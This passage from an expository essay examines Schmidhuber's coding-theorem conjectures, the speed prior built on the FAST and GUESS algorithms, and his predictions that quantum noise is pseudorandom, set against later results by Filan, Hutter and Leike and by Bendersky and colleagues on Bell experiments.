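If the shortest EOM program for a history has 1,000 bits, the history's probability is at least 2^−1000 and at most a constant times 2^−980. The shortest program alone contributes 2^−1000, which gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, Schmidhuber again places the strings on a line, giving each string x an interval of length P^E(x). An interval of length 2^−k contains a binary fraction of about k bits, so an EOM can find x from that fraction and a fixed routine. The program must also encode k to mark where the fraction ends, which adds on the order of log k bits.

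Theorem 5.4 extends the upper bound to GTM descriptions for any machine whose cumulative probabilities are limit-computable, and Theorem 5.5 does the same for every limit-computable semimeasure. If such a semimeasure gives x a probability of 2^−k, some GTM program of length k plus a logarithmic term and a constant converges to a string that begins with x. So if no short GTM program converges to a string that begins with x, every limit-computable prior gives x a low probability.

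Schmidhuber conjectured, partly from what he called "wishful thinking", that the logarithmic correction is unnecessary for P^M (Conjecture 5.1), P^E (5.2) and P^G (5.3). Péter Gács had already shown that the analogous statement is false for M, but M concerns the beginnings of outputs rather than the complete outputs that the conjectures cover.

*A coding theorem for Enumerable Output Machines* (Poland, 2004) proved a theorem for EOMs without the correction, using a different definition of complexity. In Schmidhuber's definition, the machine must stop reading at the end of the program. A looser definition, which Chernov and Schmidhuber describe as similar to Poland's, lets the machine read on as long as the extra bits never affect what it converges to. The program then no longer has to encode k, since about k bits are enough to keep a point inside an interval of length 2^−k, whatever digits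 follow. Poland's theorem does not settle Conjecture 5.2 as Schmidhuber worded it.

For GTMs, the definition matters. Chernov and Schmidhuber proved that with the looser definition, the complexity of a finite string equals −log₂ P^G(x) up to a constant. With the original definition, the complexity exceeds −log₂ P^G(x) by almost the full logarithmic correction for infinitely many strings, which refutes Conjecture 5.3. A GTM can revise its output, but it can't return an input bit it has already requested, so it must still determine where its program ends.

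Their theorems on infinite strings imply that Conjecture 5.3 fails there too, since K^G again exceeds −log₂ P^G by an unbounded amount. They left open whether the looser definition gives an exact match for infinite strings, as it does for finite ones, and proved only that the two quantities differ by at most a logarithmic term.

In *Enumerating Complexity Revisited* (2023), Shekhovtsov and Zakharov made progress on a related problem about programs that list the members of a set. They proved that if a random program lists exactly a given set with probability 2^−k, some program of about 2k bits also lists exactly that set. The best earlier bound for infinite sets was about 3k. Schmidhuber's intervals don't help here, because when the point passes into the interval of a later string, some ones in the output may turn back into zeros, and a program that lists a set can't withdraw a member it has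 already listed.

### Does this justify Occam's razor?

Schmidhuber concludes that his theorems partly justify Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. If the prior over universes is limit-computable, any single universe without a short description is very improbable.

Part of this follows from counting. Under any prior, fewer than 1,000 universes can have a probability above a thousandth, so beyond some level of complexity, no universe does. Describability adds a rate, with probability falling almost as fast as 2^−K^G, but the constant in Theorem 5.5 depends on the prior. For example, a prior that puts all its probability on one random history of a million bits is computable by a program of about a million bits. The constant for that prior is also about a million bits, so the theorem doesn't imply that the history is improbable.

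The argument therefore needs a prior with a short description, which is hard to justify unless we already prefer simplicity. Sterkenburg's thesis examines the corresponding question of whether Solomonoff's theory formalizes Occam's razor. One reason to doubt that the universal CEM does so is that its weights depend on each CEM's position on a list, and we could move any finite number of complicated CEMs to the front without losing dominance. The preference for simplicity comes from the decision to include all CEMs and nothing else, and that decision is an assumption about the world.

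Although each complex universe is improbable under P^E, Schmidhuber points out that the total probability of all universes with complexity above n does not go to zero as n grows, because programs that endlessly copy coin flips keep a fixed share of the probability. This affects whether we should expect the noise in our universe to be genuine. Suppose the laws of physics take 1,000 bits, a routine that copies coin flips takes 30, and a certain pseudorandom generator takes 100. The universes with genuine noise then have a total prior probability of about 2^−1030, while the one with that generator has about 2^−1100. This comparison favours genuine noise until an observer finds that the generator reproduces well over 70 bits of recorded noise. The generator would then be the better explanation, since fewer than one in 2^70 of the noisy universes would match that record.

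The choice of machine also matters, since a 500-bit compiler can change a universe's prior probability by a factor of 2^500. EOMs have a further bias that no constant factor bounds. If we flip every bit of Omega, no short EOM program can produce the first n bits of the result. Otherwise, as with the reversed halting-problem noise, a halting program could approximate Omega from below and above until it had determined the first n bits, which would compress Omega. The universal CEM therefore gives the first n bits of flipped Omega a probability of only about 2^−n, up to a factor polynomial in n, while the probability of Omega's first n bits stays above a fixed positive constant. Two universes that differ only in which outcome of a random event we label 1 can thus have very different priors.

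Even if the prior is right, we may be unable to tell, because our universe could have a short EOM program that we can never find. Noise taken from Omega passes every effective test of randomness, so no such test could distinguish it from coin flips. Schmidhuber concedes that the regularities favoured by P^E or μ^E may be undetectable in principle, and that these results may therefore interest philosophers more than people with practical aims.

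## The speed prior and its predictions about our universe

Solomonoff's M ignores running time. If a 50-bit program prints a string only after 2^1000 steps, M still gives that string a probability of at least 2^−50. The larger priors go further and favour Omega, even though the time a program needs to find Omega's first n bits grows faster than any computable function of n. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber objects that ignoring running time does not match our intuitive notion of simplicity. His alternative first appeared in the 2000 report and is a prior based on the fastest way of computing a string. It uses only monotone machines.

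### FAST

The Great Programmer's method of 1997 gives program number k on its list one of every 2^k steps. It computes every universe as quickly as that universe's fastest program, up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. A ten-bit program that is number 1,500 on the list, for example, runs 2^1500 times more slowly than it would alone.

FAST, which Schmidhuber adapted from a search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973, has a much smaller constant. It works in phases, and in phase i it runs every program of length l ≤ i for 2^(i−l) steps. In phase 12, for example, a two-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a ten-bit program gets four. Because no program is the beginning of another, phase i takes at most 2^i steps, about twice as many as the phase before. Each phase restarts every program, but this wastes little time because all the earlier phases together take only about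 as long as the current one. A ten-bit program takes at most a few thousand times longer under FAST than it would alone.

The Levin complexity of a string x measures how soon FAST reaches it:

Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs p that print x, of l(p) + log₂ t(p, x),

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling the running time adds as much to Kt as one more bit of program. FAST first prints x in phase Kt(x), rounded up to a whole number.

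### From running time to probability

Schmidhuber then postulates that everything the most efficient method cannot compute within time t has a total prior probability inversely proportional to t. Since each phase of FAST takes about twice as long as the one before, it should have half the probability. Phase i therefore gets 2^−i, and the speed prior is

S(x) = Σ 2^−i · S_i(x), summed over all phases i,

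where S_i(x) is the sum of 2^−l(p) over all programs p that print a string beginning with x in phase i.

A coin-flipping algorithm called GUESS produces strings with these probabilities, up to a constant factor. In *The New AI*'s version, GUESS runs a universal machine with an initial budget of one step. Whenever the number of steps exceeds the budget, GUESS tosses a coin, doubling the budget on heads and ending the run on tails. Whenever the machine needs a new bit of its program, GUESS tosses a coin to supply the bit and halves the budget.

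We can now work out how much one program adds to S. A program of length l that takes t steps first finishes in phase l + log₂ t, and it finishes again in every later phase. The probabilities of these phases add up to 2^(1−l)/t. Multiplying by 2^−l, the weight of the program within each phase, gives

2^(1−2l)/t.

Length counts twice because a longer program is less likely to come up and also gets a smaller share of the time.

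Suppose a ten-bit program takes 2^10 steps to print x, and a five-bit program takes 2^30. The first finishes in phase 20 and adds 2^−29 to S(x). The second finishes in phase 35 and adds 2^−39. By length alone, the second would have 32 times the weight of the first, but under S the first has 1,024 times the weight of the second.

### Computing S and predicting with it

We can compute S to any accuracy by running enough phases. After k phases, the remaining ones have a total probability of 2^−k, so they can't add more than that to S(x). Twenty phases determine S(x) to within a millionth. M has no such cutoff, because a ten-bit program that has printed nothing after a trillion steps may still print x and add 2^−10 to M(x), and no halting program can compute how long to wait for every such program.

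Schmidhuber's Theorem 6.1 shows that slow programs contribute a vanishing share of the speed prior S as the data grow. Suppose a program of length l prints the first n bits of a history within f(n) steps, and g(n) grows faster than f(n). The contribution of programs that need at least g(n) steps then becomes negligible compared with that of programs that need at most f(n). All the slow programs together add at most 2/g(n), while the fast program alone adds at least 2^(−2l)/f(n), so the ratio is at most 2^(2l+1) · f(n)/g(n). For example, if a ten-bit program prints n bits in n steps, then after a billion bits, all the programs that need n² steps together have at most about 0.2% of the ten-bit program's weight. For long programs, the factor 2^(2l+1) is so large that the theorem may take effect only after an immense amount of data. To predict what follows the observed data x, Schmidhuber chooses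 the continuation y with the smallest Kt(xy).

In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) gave the first general answers about how well this works if the data do not come from S. They also proposed a variant, S_Kt, in which a program's length counts only once, so the program contributes 2^−l/t. In the example above, S_Kt gives the ten-bit program 32,768 times the weight of the five-bit one. They proved the following results, in which "polynomial time" means that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the string's length.

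| | S | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program, up to a constant | 2^(−2l)/t | 2^(−l)/t |
| Sequences it provably predicts | deterministic ones computable in polynomial time | also random ones whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time |
| Time that suffices to approximate it | exponential | doubly exponential |
| The same, along a sequence computable in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |

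Over n predictions on the deterministic sequences, either prior makes a number of errors that grows only as log n. On the random ones, S_Kt makes at most on the order of √(n log n) more errors than a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The proof of this second bound fails for S because of the double penalty on length. A record of n coin flips has a true probability of 2^−n, but the proof guarantees it only about 2^−2n under S, and the ratio between the two grows with every flip. Filan and colleagues suspect that the bound itself fails for S.

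S_Kt takes longer to compute because long programs contribute more to it. Programs longer than k bits can together contribute up to 1/(k+1), so computing S_Kt to within one thousandth may require about 1,000 phases, and the last phase alone takes around 2^1000 steps.

Neither prior is computable in polynomial time for all strings. As with limit-computable priors, the proof uses a sequence that always continues with the bit to which the prior assigns the lower probability. If the prior were computable in polynomial time, this sequence would be too, so the prior should make few errors on the sequence, but it would be wrong at every step. Besides the question of random sequences, Filan and colleagues left open whether their error bounds can be improved and how much time beyond polynomial the priors need.

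### Age, quantum computers and noise

Schmidhuber's predictions for physics assume that our universe's history is a sample from the speed prior S. The first is that the universe will last 2^n times its present age with a probability of at most 2^−n. This follows because GUESS doubles its budget only when a coin toss comes up heads, so however long a history has run, the chance that its computation will run twice as long is at most one half. For a universe 13.8 billion years old, the chance of reaching 14 trillion years is at most about one in a thousand. J. Richard Gott's 1993 argument, which assumes that we observe a thing at a random moment of its lifetime, gives the same odds.

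The prediction depends on how much computation each tick of the universe's clock takes. The bound holds if later ticks take at least as much computation as earlier ones. But if the first second after the big bang took 99.9% of all the computation so far, the universe could reach a thousand times its present age before the total doubled. Schmidhuber considers a constant amount of computation per tick a reasonable guess, and concedes that nobody can verify the prediction.

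*The New AI* adds that large quantum computers will not work well, because computing what they do would take exponentially growing resources. The obvious way to simulate n quantum bits on an ordinary computer tracks 2^n numbers, which is about 10^30 for a hundred bits. In a 2012 talk, published as *In the beginning was the code* (2013), Schmidhuber called quantum computation "sexy, but dead" and said that the largest number any quantum computer had factored was still 15. The Serious Science lecture more cautiously limits the prediction to general-purpose machines that could break codes. It allows that adiabatic machines, which change their state slowly towards a solution, and machines that simulate quantum systems may work well. Evidence could count against this prediction more easily than against the others. A large quantum computer that solved problems for which no fast ordinary method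 exists would show that our universe takes a lot of computation.

The speed prior S predicts that nothing in nature is truly random. Some short and fast pseudorandom generator would determine when each neutron decays, and the decays of widely separated neutrons may follow a common pattern. The same would apply to measurements on entangled particles, whose results are correlated even at great distances. Schmidhuber does not expect the generator to be trivial, because a universe with a trivial one might be too simple for observers like us to evolve.

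This prediction follows from the way GUESS handles input. Each bit of genuine noise halves the budget, and GUESS needs another head to compensate. A million bits of noise therefore require about a million extra heads, which have a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. This limits the total probability of all universes with that much noise, whatever the noise bits are. A pseudorandom generator halves the budget only for the bits of its own program, which it reads once, and after that it needs only running time. Under the prior P^E, by contrast, universes with endless coin flips keep a fixed share of the probability.

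But the variant S_Kt does not lead to the same conclusion. If a 30-bit routine copies n coin flips to the output, S_Kt gives each of the 2^n possible records 2^−(30+n)/t, for a total of 2^−30/t. A 100-bit generator that runs equally fast gets only 2^−100/t, so genuine noise has the same prior advantage over the generator as under P^E.

S_Kt also penalizes slow programs, and it satisfies the postulate as *The New AI* words it, because everything that no method can compute within time t has a total probability of at most 1/t. The original postulate instead measures the time that FAST needs, which doubles with every noise bit because FAST has to go through all the possible records. To conclude that the noise in our universe is pseudorandom, we therefore have to assume that something like FAST is computing it, as well as that slow computation is improbable.

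### Would a programmer use FAST?

In 1997 Schmidhuber assumed that the Great Programmer did not care how long the computation took. In the 2000 report, he argues that a programmer with large but limited resources would choose the fastest way of computing all universes, as he would himself. He also considers the possibility that our universe is an accidental by-product of someone using Levin's search to solve a hard problem. The search would run every short program for a while, and some of those programs might compute inhabited universes. In either case, the inhabitants cannot tell which phase of the computation they are in, but they can assume that long computations are rarer than short ones. The Serious Science lecture supports the 1/t rule by comparison with our own computers, where most data took microseconds to compute, a few files took hours, and very few took days.

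The deliberate programmer poses a difficulty because FAST saves time only for someone who wants to compute every universe. If a universe like ours has a 1,000-bit program, FAST needs at least about 2^1000 times as many steps as that program alone to reach the present day. A programmer who knew which universe to run and had to save computing time would run only that one.

The accidental version avoids this, since someone searching for a solution doesn't know the right program in advance. But Levin's search is not the only good method. *The New AI* describes an algorithm by Hutter that looks for proofs that a program is correct and fast, and concentrates on the programs with the best proven time limits. It reduces the constant slowdown factor to barely more than 1, but adds a fixed delay that may be huge. There is no reason to expect the by-products of such a search to follow S.

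The 1/t rule is also a guess about how budgets are distributed. If the probability of a budget of at least t fell as 1/√t instead, a computation would have a 71% chance, rather than 50%, of reaching twice its current running time.

As a partial answer, Schmidhuber argues that if a slower method or a different computer produced our universe, its histories would follow some other prior S′ that S dominates. Predictions based on S would then be nearly as good as predictions based on S′. This argument covers methods less efficient than FAST, but not a programmer who runs one chosen universe or one who supplies real coin flips.

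### Bell experiments

In each round of a Bell experiment, two distant observers, Alice and Bob, each receive one of two entangled particles, choose one of two measurements, and get one of two results. The physicist John Bell proved that the correlations between the results cannot exceed a certain limit if neither result depends on the distant choice and the choices are independent of the particles. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations above this limit, and experiments have found them. If the choices are independent, a deterministic model must therefore let some results depend on the distant observer's choice. This dependence need not allow Alice to send Bob a message. Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum theory, includes such a dependence, but nobody can use it to send messages because nobody can know the exact initial conditions.

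Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016) proved in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* that a computable model cannot hide the dependence in this way. They assume that a program computes Bob's result from both choices and the round number, and that Alice and Bob know an upper limit on how fast the program's running time grows.

Bob then tries to learn the program by going through all programs within the time limit and adopting the first one that agrees with every result so far. When it makes a mistake, he moves on to the next one that fits. After finitely many mistakes he has a program that is always right, although he never knows that he has found it.

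Bob has to know Alice's choices in order to learn, but he must not know them in advance if they are to carry a message. They agree on a schedule that mixes two kinds of rounds. In learning rounds, they use prearranged choices. In signalling rounds, Alice's choice is a bit of her message, and Bob picks a measurement whose result, according to his current program, depends on that bit. The schedule has to be so irregular that nobody could win unlimited money by betting on it with computations inside the time limit. If the two kinds of rounds simply alternated, the particles' program might behave differently in the signalling rounds, and Bob would never learn how. A program with somewhat more time can compute a sufficiently irregular schedule.

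The number of rounds Bob needs is finite but has no known upper bound. If he needed 10^20 rounds of a nanosecond each, the experiment would last about 3,200 years, and the message would travel faster than light only if he and Alice were more than 3,200 light years apart. On the time limit, Bendersky and colleagues point out that physics restricts how many operations per second a given mass can perform, but that restriction applies to computers inside our universe, not to a computer that runs it. Alice and Bob would have to guess the time limit, and any sufficiently high guess would work.

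The theorem is awkward for Schmidhuber, who expects the results of entangled measurements to show "nonlocal algorithmic regularity". If physicists found the generator he wants them to look for, and could run it fast enough, Bob could skip the learning and read Alice's messages immediately. Bendersky and colleagues conclude that nature contains truly unpredictable processes, if we accept that nobody can signal faster than light. But their theorem does not rule out noise taken from Omega, because no program computes Omega's bits within any time limit. It therefore counts against the universes that S favours, but not against the slower ones that only the larger priors favour.

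Schmidhuber avoids the proof of signalling by having a program compute the measurement choices too. In the 2012 talk he said Bell knew that deterministic universes with deterministic observers are compatible with all observations. *Implications of computer science principles for quantum physics* (Bendersky, de la Torre and colleagues, 2014) describes a related loophole. If Alice or Bob chooses measurements with an algorithm, the measuring devices can learn it from the earlier choices, just as Bob learns the particles' program in the later paper. Once they can predict the next choice, they can produce any correlations without communicating during the round. The devices need many rounds to learn, but a program that computes the whole universe already contains whatever determines the choices. No schedule of choices is then too hard for it to predict, so the proof no longer applies.

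This reply preserves determinism, but it requires the program to coordinate choices and results exactly as quantum mechanics predicts, whether the choices come from a coin, a person or the light of a distant star. Such a program may exist, but S assigns it high probability only if it is also short and fast, and Schmidhuber does not provide one.

### Looking for the generator

Simple statistical tests cannot settle whether quantum noise is pseudorandom. Schmidhuber notes in the lecture that the digits of π look random, with any block of three digits appearing about once in a thousand places, yet a very short program prints them all.

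A more powerful test is possible in principle. The 2014 paper by Bendersky and colleagues gives a procedure for determining which of two sequences came from a computer and which came from fair coin flips. It runs all programs in parallel and stops when a program of l bits has reproduced the first k·l bits of either sequence. With k = 20, a 100-bit program would have to match 2,000 bits, and the chance that any program matches the coin flips by luck is about one in 500,000. A modified version works even if about a fifth of the recorded bits are wrong.

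The procedure always stops because one of the two sequences is certain to be computable, but a record of neutron decays may not be. The search will eventually find the generator if the decays are pseudorandom, but it may go on forever if they are random. Trying all 100-bit programs at a billion billion per second would take about 40,000 years, even if each program finished instantly. This is why *The New AI* calls the prediction verifiable but not necessarily falsifiable within a time fixed in advance.

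Any pattern would be harder to find in real data because physicists record only a tiny fraction of all decays. The pattern in the numbers from 1 to 100 is obvious, for example, but not if only 7, 19, 54 and 57 are recorded. Schmidhuber also mentions that the program of our universe might somehow prevent its inhabitants from discovering the generator. In 2003 he suggested that evidence was lacking mainly because few people had looked for it. The undated lecture repeats the prediction without reporting any evidence for it, and says that everything that now seems random will "at some point" turn out not to be.
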